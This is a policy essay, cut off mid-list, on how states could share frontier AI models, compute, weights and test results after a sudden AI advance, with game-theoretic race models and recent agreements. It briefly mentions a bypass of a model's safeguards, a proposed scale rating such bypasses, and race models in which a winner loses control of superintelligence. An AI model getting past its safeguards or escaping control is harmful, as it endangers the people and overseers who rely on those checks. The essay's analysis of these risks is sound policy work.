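Sharing an AI model for testing poses a fairly concrete danger to the leader. A Chinese team that tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off could use it to find flaws in widely used software and exploit them before anyone fixed them. The team could also train a Chinese model on Mythos 5's answers, a practice called distillation. In April, the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

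The testers would take a risk too. To find out whether the model could break into China's power grid, they would want to test it on a realistic copy of the grid's control systems. But the developer can monitor what users send to its model, so they might have to reveal to the developer the weaknesses they were trying to protect.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look very closely to detect cheating, which exposes a great deal besides the weapon if the technology is integrated throughout the country. Arms control is very unlikely when both conditions hold, a combination they call the "dead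 zone".

AI models seem to belong there. According to Anthropic, the bypass that led to the June order amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company considered this routine defensive work, while the US government treated it as a threat to national security. If those two could not agree, American and Chinese inspectors would probably find it no easier. Models like Mythos also have many users. Banks use them to secure their software, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries. A thorough inspection might therefore reveal intelligence methods as well as the model's abilities.

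One advantage of a sharing agreement over the agreements in this theory is that it requires much less openness. The leader only has to produce a particular model or result, whereas inspectors verifying a ban must satisfy themselves that nothing forbidden exists anywhere. But sharing also provides less reassurance, since the follower cannot know whether the leader has a better model that it has not reported.

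### Narrower disclosures

The disclosure that reveals the least is a dated notice that a model has passed an agreed test. This notice would be enough to recover the 90 days lost in the example.

A developer can strengthen such a notice with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once the document is published, anyone can check that the two match. Anthropic already publishes hashes for flaws that Mythos Preview has found and that software makers have not yet repaired. A leader could publish the hash of its full test results on day 0 and release the results when it was safe. This would prove that the leader had not altered the results in the meantime, but not that the tests were honest.

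States could also let an intermediary do the testing. China might give a trusted institute a simplified imitation of its grid and receive only a score, not the model's answers. The developer would have to agree not to record the test, or it could learn about the grid. Britain would like this role, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has presented the country as an "honest broker" in AI. But Chinese officials might doubt the independence of an American ally whose own access in September depended on the White House.

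The same approach could work when someone finds a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would rate how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. Governments could exchange these ratings without revealing the method. A shared scale might also have helped in June, when Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was.

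The leader could often share security fixes without sharing the model that found the flaws. By June, Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. One set of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, would have let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Linux's developers have since fixed them, and the update protects anyone who installs it, including users in China.

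Repairs also have limits. They don't protect software that only China uses, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is on machines that have not yet installed it. Anthropic says checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. The leader's intelligence agencies might also object to fixing flaws they were exploiting. But the follower can benefit from a repair without trusting the leader's account of its models.

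## Sharing models, computing power and joint projects

A security fix protects only the software it was written for. A state whose railways run on programs that nobody else uses must find the flaws itself, which requires a capable model and enough compute to run it. Sharing these would help a follower more than sending a notice or a test result, but the leader would also give up more control.

### How much control changes hands

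The leading state gives up the least when it lets another state use a model over a network. The US export order of June 2026 showed how quickly such access can end.

A share of the economic proceeds, such as a percentage of AI companies' profits, transfers no technology. It still ranks above network use because the recipient can spend the money on anything from new control systems for its power grid to a rival AI programme. The leader can stop future payments but can't control how the recipient spends the money it has already been paid.

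A recipient of reserved computing time runs programs it chooses in someone else's data centre. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, that the provider can adjust or withdraw this access as needed. The provider could also classify customers' jobs to catch anyone training a dangerous model. A ministry can't test a secret model with compute alone, but if it has access to the model, extra compute makes it less likely that the budget runs out before testing reveals what the model can do.

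Chips on the recipient's own territory are much harder to supervise. The leader can refuse to sell more, which matters because, as Belfield notes, each generation soon falls behind the next. But the chips already delivered keep working. Gan's model of catch-up time gives a rough idea of how much a gift of chips would help. In that model, a state must quadruple its compute to double the speed of its own research, so doubling the follower's compute would make its research about 1.4 times as fast. Copying from the leader would be no faster than before, so the catch-up time would fall only from 12 months to about ten. Even this would require an enormous gift. Doubling China's compute would take roughly a seventh to a fifth of what the United States has, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates is used.

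If the leader hands over a model's weights, the follower catches up on that model the day they arrive. The follower's experts could then test the model on a realistic replica of their own grid without revealing the grid's weaknesses to the developer, which is very hard to arrange any other way. The follower would still lack the leader's next model. It could use the shared model for AI research, but it could run only as many copies as its chips allowed.

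Joint development also passes on know-how, because members' engineers take home what they learn. They see the model while it is still in training, so they can start to assess it before it is finished. Joint development therefore ranks highest, although members don't necessarily have any say over how the others use the resulting model.

| What the leader shares | Help with assessment | Help with defences | Follower's catch-up time | Can the leader withdraw it? | Main misuse |
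|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use over a network | Shows what the model does within limits the developer sets | Good while the service lasts | Slightly shorter if the follower trains on the answers | Yes, at once | Attacks that get past the filters; distillation |
| Share of proceeds | Pays for testers | Pays for repairs and staff | Shorter if the money goes into AI | Future payments only | Weapons or a rival AI programme |
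| Reserved computing time | Allows longer tests of models the recipient can already reach | Runs the recipient's own defensive tools | Shorter if the recipient may train models, otherwise little change | Yes, at once | Hidden training runs |
| Chips | Same as computing time, with little supervision | Same as computing time, with little supervision | Shorter while the chips stay competitive | Future deliveries only | Military training runs; resale |
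| Weights | Full tests, in secret and without safeguards | Strong, even if the two states fall out | Zero for that model, shorter for the next | No | Any use, including attack; theft by others |
| Joint development | Starts during training | Depends on what members may take home | Could vanish for members who learn the methods | Future access only | Spying and leaks, plus whatever members' own access allows |

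The forms of sharing that help most with assessment are also those the leader cannot take back. A leader will therefore prefer to offer network access, which may be enough for a follower that mainly wants to repair its systems. But a grid operator that relies on a foreign model could lose access to it when the two governments quarrel, which is when an attack is most likely.

### GovAI's account of benefit sharing

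Most writing on sharing AI is about development rather than war. Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They sort the options by what is shared.

Governments and companies could share the compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models that go into AI. They could widen access to finished systems through subsidies, lower prices or open weights. When the report appeared, a year of ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Or they could share the money, for example through foreign aid, a global fund or shares in AI companies.

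One financial option, the "windfall clause", is close to pre-agreed sharing. An AI company would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The threshold works as a trigger, and the company signs before it knows whether it will ever reach it. The promise might still be hard to keep, because a company that reached the threshold would owe a great deal of money and its shareholders might object. OpenAI started with a cap on its investors' returns that had a similar purpose, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap.

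Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind such proposals. The first is development, which includes raising incomes in poorer countries and helping workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is self-determination, a country's ability to build, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue foreign control. The third is geopolitical self-interest. States share to get others to accept safety standards, make losing a race less damaging, improve common defences or win partners.

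The motives favour different forms of sharing. Money is probably best for reducing poverty, because people can spend it on whatever they need most. A country that wants self-determination would do better with chips and training for its own engineers. A government that wants influence has reason to prefer network access, which it can withdraw from a partner that stops cooperating. The partner may well call this coercion. A partner that had planned around the promised help could be more vulnerable if the leader reneged than if it had never had the help.

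Most of the options in the GovAI report are for low- and middle-income countries, so few would help a rival much in assessing a sudden advance. The report suggests that a dominant United States might offer its competitors limited, conditional sharing to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. But it also predicts that sharing will be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. That would presumably include the weeks after a sudden advance, which is a reason to settle the terms earlier.

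### Offering benefits in return for restraint

*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes sharing as a trade. The United States might give a competitor narrow AI models that are much more useful for defence than for attack. In return, the competitor would promise to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American model weights. With its lead secure, the United States could slow down and spend more time on safety research. The trade with allies would be different. Taiwan, for instance, might receive money and stronger American protection in exchange for a reliable supply of chips and tighter export controls against competitors.

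Whether a follower accepts a leader's offer to share depends on what it expects from racing and how far it trusts the leader. Suppose the follower has a 20% chance of winning a race for a prize worth 100 points, and must give up 10 points to take part. Racing is then worth 10 points on average. A promise of 20 points from the leader's future proceeds is better only if the follower thinks the leader is more likely than not to keep it. If the leader also delivers a defensive model worth 5 points on the day they sign, the follower needs only to think it has more than a one-in-four chance of getting the promised 20. So the leader can make up for some of the follower's distrust by handing over part of the benefit at the start.

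In practice, the leader would probably have to offer more, because the follower must also consider what the leader might do to it after winning, and so may insist on a share of power.

There is some precedent for sharing protective technology with a rival. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States gives other governments, including China, data on objects in orbit to help prevent satellite collisions. The case for sharing is stronger for orbital data than for AI, because a collision scatters debris that endangers everyone's satellites, and a collision warning is of little use as a weapon. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, so the leader would have to restrict it, for example by letting the recipient scan only code it could show was its own.

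A defensive model also does little for the assessment itself, because the recipient learns almost nothing from it about the leader's newest model.

### Three designs for a permanent institution

If governments have to negotiate a new trade after every jump, much of the time for assessing it may pass before they agree. Several writers therefore propose creating an institution in advance. Belfield wants the United States and its allies to build frontier models together, backed by an agreement on who may import the best chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at the University of Oxford, proposes a similar project for countries other than the United States and China. The most far-reaching plan would put most of the world's frontier compute under one international organisation.

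| | US-led allied partnership | Bridge-power project | Compute organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and leading AI and chip companies | Countries with substantial AI talent or compute, but too little to stay at the frontier alone | Any willing state, ideally including the United States and China |
| Assets | A huge computing cluster in the United States, with early claims on new chips | Pooled data centres, researchers and data | Most frontier compute, at a few monitored sites |
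| Who decides | The US government, after informing or consulting the others | Appointed managers, overseen by member governments; the founders would settle the details | A strong executive at first; a large minority of members could stop dangerous work |
| Entry conditions | Money or other resources, strict security and possibly membership of the Secure Chips Agreement | A contribution of money, compute, data or staff | Transfer of frontier compute and acceptance of monitoring |

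#### Belfield's allied partnership

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to a country unless an international inspectorate had found that the country followed common safety rules. Belfield models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which similarly restricts exports of nuclear material. Only a few countries would have to take part, because the companies that control the hardest steps in making these chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

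The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and use them to train a frontier model. Members could then use the model over a network, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could receive the weights. If the first model succeeded, chipmakers might sell their best products to the partnership first, which would push private developers to join. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which an ally's tier reflected how much it paid, what technology it received and how soon it got access. The F-35 was also notorious for delays and cost overruns, and similar delays would make it hard for the partnership to keep up with AI.

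Allies would gain a lot of time if the partnership had to tell its members when a training run would start and how much compute it would use. If training takes 60 days and ends on day 0, a British ministry inside the project could begin preparing on day −60. That is 150 days earlier than the ministry in the earlier example, which heard of the model on day 90.

However, the allies would have no vote. An American president could keep them informed throughout training and still deny them the finished model. Belfield replies that allies could withdraw and take their resources with them, and might even start a project without the United States. But Belfield concedes that this would be a distinctly second-best option for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because they rely on American protection against China.

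Belfield would exclude China from the partnership, considering the risk of espionage unacceptable. In Belfield's analysis, a state that expects to lose the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten coercion, ranging from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes. A joint project might make negotiation more attractive, because it would be difficult to persuade several allied governments and companies to support a surprise attack in secret. The partnership would also produce risk assessments and test results for its members, and could send China edited versions. If these reached Beijing by day 0, they would give China as much warning as a formal notice. Without them, China would face a stronger opponent and have no more time than before.

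Unlike current export controls, the chip agreement offers China a way to regain access to advanced chips, but China would have to satisfy the inspectorate. Belfield thinks the inspectorate will more likely consist only of American allies. If so, China would probably regard the offer as empty.

#### The bridge-power project

Abecassis and colleagues call countries "bridge powers" if they have serious AI capabilities but cannot sustain frontier development alone. They argue that these countries will otherwise have to choose between falling behind and depending on foreign models, which the supplier can restrict.

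The bridge powers would start far behind the United States. According to figures used by Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had compute equal to about 1.08 million H100 chips in October 2025, while the other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. The European Union plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. Together they would have at least six times as many chips as that G7 figure. This would help, but in the memo's forecast a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cluster behind it about $20.6 billion. The project would therefore bet on better methods and unusually reliable models instead of trying to match American spending.

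The memo is more optimistic about finding researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. But some of them now work for American companies, and the project would have to persuade them to leave.

Members would have guaranteed access to their own model, whatever the US government decided. A British tester shut out of American models, as happened in September 2026, could at least study a comparable system with its safeguards off. Access would probably speed up assessment, because members' experts would already know how such models behave. It would not help them find out when an American or Chinese developer had made an advance. In the example with the larger jump, halving the 30 days of testing would leave the ministry 30 days late instead of 45. But its grid operators could have been using the project's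 model to look for flaws all along.

The project would also depend on American chips, as the memo acknowledges in its notes. If the United States saw the project as a competitor or a security risk, it could limit chip sales, though it might instead offer the members better terms for American models. China might welcome the project if it weakened American dominance, but still try to steal its model weights. Both superpowers would have another frontier developer to watch, and the added competition could increase the pressure to race.

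#### An organisation that holds the compute

The proposed compute organisation would take over frontier development from companies and states. Members would move most of the chips used for frontier AI to a few monitored sites. The organisation would develop models there, and states would use the models for approved purposes. Its executive would at first have wide powers, like the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which oversaw two war industries in countries that had recently fought each other. To prevent abuse, a minority of perhaps 30% of members could switch off a dangerous project. As a last resort, an individual state could attack the sites, which is one reason for building them far from cities.

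If this worked, members would have more time than under either of the other designs. They would all learn of an advance together, and nobody could use the new model until the organisation approved it. Their deadline for a decision would no longer depend on how quickly a rival could prepare an attack. Members could also pause development if their experts needed longer.

The arrangement would work only as long as powerful AI needed a lot of compute. If a state found much more efficient training methods, it could make a comparable model on a small number of hidden chips. By then, the other members might have relaxed their own preparations. A government that captured the organisation would also control nearly all the world's frontier AI.

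A major power that refused to join would have good reason to fear the organisation. The organisation would have far more compute, and under the plan its members would announce in advance which outside projects they might attack. This resembles mutual assured AI malfunction and could likewise encourage outsiders to hide or rush their work. The United States would probably be the hardest country to recruit because it has the most compute to give up. A joint American–Chinese laboratory would include both superpowers, but Belfield considers it neither feasible nor desirable.

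### What governments have agreed

A guarantee of access after a sudden jump in AI progress would have to state who must provide what to whom, which event triggers the duty and how soon the recipient gets the model or compute. No agreement signed under Pax Silica, the largest American-led partnership on AI supply chains, contains these terms.

The Pax Silica coalition began in December 2025. In the opening of its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories commit themselves to shared prosperity, technological progress and economic security. In a later passage, which Компьютерное Обозрение's *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій* quotes in Ukrainian, they encourage partnerships in several parts of the technology supply chain, including frontier models, compute and semiconductors, but they do not promise to supply any of these.

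Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that Pax Silica had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, after its second summit in June 2026. A wider group of 35 economies signed a statement on AI opportunity at the same time. Bean thinks the partnership is well placed to support American leadership in technology, but notes that critics call it unfocused and non-binding.

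On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) listed the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI.

The declaration's full text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, uses the word "access" twice. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and reaffirm their cooperation in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access". The rest is almost entirely about protection. The signatories agree that theft or hostile control of AI technology and infrastructure would endanger them all, and they resolve to set up working groups. One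 of the five proposed groups would deal with security and resilience. It could, in principle, draft rules for sharing models in an emergency, but the declaration doesn't require it to.

Some members have separate arrangements that may matter more. The United Arab Emirates will host a joint AI campus with the United States, announced in 2025 and planned to reach five gigawatts, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). That is about as much power as Belfield expected the largest possible training run of 2030 to need. Hosting a data centre gives a government some leverage over it, but not a right to the models that run there.

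At a summit in Manila on 17 November, President Trump said the Quad, a partnership of the United States, India, Japan and Australia, was launching an AI accelerator and spending more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump makes AI push with Quad leaders as China rivalry grows*. An earlier statement by the four foreign ministers, quoted in Republic World's *Quad Unveils $85 Million Trusted AI Initiative*, expressed only an "intent to provide" technical and financial assistance, partly through the accelerator. The sum is less than a tenth of what Abecassis and colleagues projected a single leading training run would cost in 2026. It could pay for useful training and subsidies, but not for a country to assess a new frontier model independently.

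None of these arrangements includes China. The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but by mid-November it was not yet operating, according to VOA. Even a working channel might not cover a new model that had caused no incident.

China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested basing the organisation there. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. As Li presented it, the proposal offered cooperation but did not entitle members to a particular model or amount of compute if a Chinese developer made a sudden advance.

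### Opposition in Washington and the Chinese offer

The American government objects to international control of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said at its June summit governments should not see AI mainly through "the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). He also told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that American-led systems must become the global default.

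This position rules out the compute organisation for now and would make Belfield's inspectorate difficult to establish. It still allows a narrower agreement in which the United States gives particular governments access to particular models, because no international body would have to control anything. But the US government mostly wants other countries to become customers, and customers normally get a new model when the developer decides to sell it.

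Dennis and colleagues note that China made "shared benefits" one of the three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. After the San Francisco signing, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. A country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in asking the leader to share, so these statements are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

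Chinese companies' behaviour is somewhat better evidence. Many of them publish the weights of their models, which gives foreign governments one of the strongest forms of access in the ranking without a treaty. But they do so while American companies have better models, and giving weights away helps companies that are behind attract users. They have made no binding promise to continue, and a Chinese company that took the lead might keep the weights of its best model private, as its American competitors have.

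## Whether sharing calms a race or makes it closer

Sharing can reduce or increase race pressure. If the winner has to share the prize, coming second is less bad, so both states have less reason to take risks. But a leader that shares capability brings the follower closer to winning, and the follower may then try harder. Many offers would have both effects. For example, a state that receives a model's weights gains some of the benefits of the leader's success and a better starting point for its own research.

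### Splitting the prize

Suppose two states are racing for a prize worth 100 points and the loser gets nothing. Each can skip some safety tests, which raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points but loses it 6 points on average through accidents. The extra chance of winning is worth 10 points on average, so each state does better by skipping the tests.

If the winner must give the loser 30 points, winning is worth only 40 points more than losing. Skipping the tests then gains a state 4 points but loses it 6, so both states do better by testing properly. With these numbers, a deal makes proper testing the better choice if it brings the difference between winning and losing below 60 points.

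Strategic control is harder to share than money. Suppose 50 of the 100 points are money and 50 are the power to dictate terms to other countries, which only one state can have. If the winner hands over 30% of the money, it keeps 85 points and the loser gets 15. The difference is 70 points, so skipping the tests gains a state 7 points and is worthwhile again. To prevent this, the states would have to split the money more evenly than 60 to 40. If control were worth more than 60 of the 100 points, skipping the tests would be worthwhile even if they split the money equally.

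Sharing capability could also undo the deal. If sharing brought the two states so close that skipping tests raised a state's chance of winning by 20 points instead of 10, that state would gain 8 from skipping them under the original 70–30 split, again more than it would lose.

### Sharing research without narrowing the lead

Stafford and Trager describe an agreement in which the leader shares research but stays just as far ahead. In their model, two states collect pieces of knowledge about AI, and the leader starts with more of them. In each period, both decide whether to do research. A state that does research loses 1 point and may gain a new piece of knowledge, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each piece is worth a fixed amount in every later period, which the states split if both have it. Any new piece at the frontier might also complete "transformative AI", a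 breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains something in every later period, while the loser is left worse off.

Under the pact, the follower stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, the leader shares one of its older ones. If the leader has ten discoveries and the follower has eight, the follower receives its ninth when the leader makes its eleventh, so the gap is still two. The leader doesn't have to share the discovery that completes transformative AI, so it is certain to develop it first. If either state breaks the pact, both race from then on.

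The pact can hold without outside enforcement because the follower never falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing is as strong after 50 periods as at the start. If the follower took cash instead, the gap would grow until the leader could safely stop paying.

Whether both states want the pact depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two pieces ahead. The follower would break it if the lead were one piece, and the leader would break it if the lead were three or more.

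A rough calculation with their numbers shows why. A piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 points a period, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each period counts 5% less than the one before, so receiving 0.45 points every period forever is worth about 8.6 points today. A follower that does research has a 40% chance of finding a piece, which is worth 3.4 points on average, and loses 1.25 points to the research and its own share of the harm from accidents. Without the pact, it will therefore keep researching however far behind it is. Under the pact, it gets new pieces almost as fast without losing any points for them. Racing then adds only a chance of reaching transformative AI first, which is high enough to tempt a follower one piece behind but not one two pieces behind.

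The leader can save the same 8.6 points by refusing to hand over a piece. The follower would then start racing, and the leader would lose 0.25 points a period to the follower's accidents, which adds up to less than 5 points even if the race never ended. That loss is too small to make the leader share, so it will share only if it also fears losing the race, which it does at a gap of two but not at a gap of three.

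The general result has the same structure. As the gap grows, the follower becomes more willing to keep the pact and the leader less willing, so the pact works only at gaps where both would keep it. There may be no such gap. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 points a period to 1, the follower would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would break it at every gap. The states then race for the ordinary benefits of AI.

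In the earlier example, making defeat less damaging removed the reason to take risks, but here it removes the leader's reason to share its research. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the two kinds of sharing.

The middle range appears only when the ordinary benefits of AI are moderately large. If they are small, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without an agreement. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share even with a distant follower to stop it from experimenting. If the ordinary benefits are very large, nothing prevents a race.

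The pact doesn't always need good monitoring. Stafford and Trager tested one version in which the follower can research in secret and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. Both pacts hold for some parameter values, especially if transformative AI is still many discoveries away. That condition looks less likely to be met now than in 2022, when they wrote, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

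Stafford and Trager use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the final text promised them civilian nuclear technology. These countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they preferred to continue alone, which fits the model. But some research that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. Similarly, a follower that accepts help with ordinary AI would learn things useful for the research it had given up.

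China would also have to accept permanent second place in the most important technology. Nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lag into pieces of knowledge, so the model cannot show whether the pact would work at the current gap between the United States and China.

### How a lead pays for safety

The case against sharing capability starts from the idea that a leader can use its lead to be more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

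Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, it gets s × (1 − enmity). Overtaking is better whenever s × enmity is greater than 0.3. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of 0.3 divided by enmity, and any more would tempt the follower to overtake. In general,

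leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the teams split the prize 70 to 30, losing is worth about 43% as much as winning, so enmity falls to 0.57 and the risk to 48%. But if the same deal also halved the lead from 0.3 to 0.15, the risk would rise to 74%, slightly higher than with no deal.

Sharing capability therefore helps in this model only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. That may be possible. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust by sharing technologies and by running joint projects, which would also reduce the number of competitors. When teams know each other's capabilities, every additional team makes a disaster more likely. This counts against schemes that would help a third group of countries build their own frontier models.

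A different model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), leads to nearly the opposite advice for some rivals. Each state can use a new technology now or wait until it understands the dangers better. A hostile follower that is behind but still has some chance may gamble on an unsafe version, and the risk of that gamble falls if the follower catches up. The paper compares this follower to a runner who is losing narrowly and can win only by cutting a corner. A runner level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating, and one far behind gives up.

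If enmity is only moderate or the follower is weak, catching up makes matters worse, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. China is capable and its relations with the United States are poor, so it may well be the sort of follower that becomes safer when it catches up. But this depends on how hostile the two governments are, and neither model includes a way to measure that.

### Time to be careful

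Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives a more concrete reason to protect the lead. A developer might have a very advanced AI that works but need another six months to make it controllable. If competitors have the same algorithms and are right behind, a developer that spends those six months on safety may lose the lead to someone less careful. The same is true if the safe version is much slower than the unsafe one, because only a developer with a comfortable lead could use an AI that ran at a hundredth of the speed.

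In Gan's main example, the follower relies so heavily on copying that a leader six months ahead can halt for 12 months before the follower catches up. If the leader gave away enough research to close half the gap, it could still halt for just over eight months, which is enough for Bostrom's six months of safety work.

Sharing compute would be more dangerous. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. The follower does all its own research, so it doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It needs less than six months because it is repeating the leader's recent work with more chips than the leader had at the time. The leader in Bostrom's example could no longer finish its safety work in time.

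In Gan's model of a mutual pause, deterring such a follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At Gan's standard price for monitoring, the two governments would never agree to pause. At half that price they could agree, but the agreement would be close to its limit from the start.

The United States and China are far from having equal compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States would have to give over two-fifths of its chips to China for them to have equal amounts. But if an international organisation pooled the world's frontier compute and then collapsed, it could leave the two countries with similar shares.

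Bostrom supports some kinds of sharing. Developers could own shares in each other's companies, which reveals no code and gives them less reason to put speed ahead of safety, since they expect to benefit even if they lose. He also thinks sharing safety methods is clearly good, as long as not too much else leaks out with them. Stafford and colleagues are less sure, because a state that had avoided a dangerous technology may decide to use it once a discovery makes it somewhat safer, and the total risk can go up.

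The timing of openness matters too. Research published long before the final stage of a race would probably have spread by then anyway, so the leader loses little by releasing it. A developer could therefore be open at first and become secretive later. But as Bostrom points out, a developer that can change its mind hasn't committed to sharing anything when the valuable discoveries are made.

### When information makes a race worse

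Sharing information seems harmless by comparison, because a government that knows what a rival has can prepare for it. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information often increases the risk. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.5:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
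|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Most of the extra danger comes from teams learning how strong they are. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has less to lose from a disaster than a team that knows nothing and assumes it has an even chance of winning. Telling the teams about each other as well makes little difference, and whether it helps depends on how hostile they are to each other.

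These results depend on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a small lead only makes winning more likely, and a race is more "decisive" the more a small lead matters. States relax if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they discover that they are close.

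In the main numerical example, letting states know each other's capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness, which measures how much small leads matter, is below 6, and secrecy is safer above that. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

Their historical examples suggest that disclosure can either calm a race or intensify it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it found that it had 40 and the Soviet Union only four. Honest disclosure might have prevented that build-up. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and it pushed President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme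 that he had treated as a low priority.

These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose only four main cases, and a state can build missiles quickly without building them unsafely.

Their account of the atomic bomb is more useful for judging AI. In it, the race became more decisive as the remaining steps became clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the British and American governments had a much better idea of what building one would take. They spent far more, and the Americans went ahead with the first test even though some of their scientists still feared it might set fire to the atmosphere.

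AI may be going the same way. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited a survey that put human-level AI decades away, and they warned against hype. Progress since then has been much faster than that survey implied. If governments conclude that the last steps now depend mostly on effort and compute, telling them that they are nearly level with each other could become dangerous.

Stafford and Trager make two good points in reply. First, information does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model because each team knows exactly what it must do to beat the other, but nobody yet knows exactly what transformative AI requires. Second, the teams in the model interact only once, whereas states that deal with each other repeatedly can use information to detect and respond to cheating. Without that information, they could not have an agreement.

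An agreement could also be selective about what states share. A follower that wants to protect its power grid needs to know what the leader's new model can do to the grid, but not how close its own researchers are to building the same thing, although it may be able to guess.

Sharing the weights of a dangerous model also means that two states could cause an accident with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, the level of safety can fall by 45%.

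### Four strategic worlds

The models so far mostly ask how carefully states race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether they would race at all. Two states each choose to pause work on superintelligence or to race. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the result, which is a catastrophe for both. Depending on the numbers, the states end up in one of four worlds:

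- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
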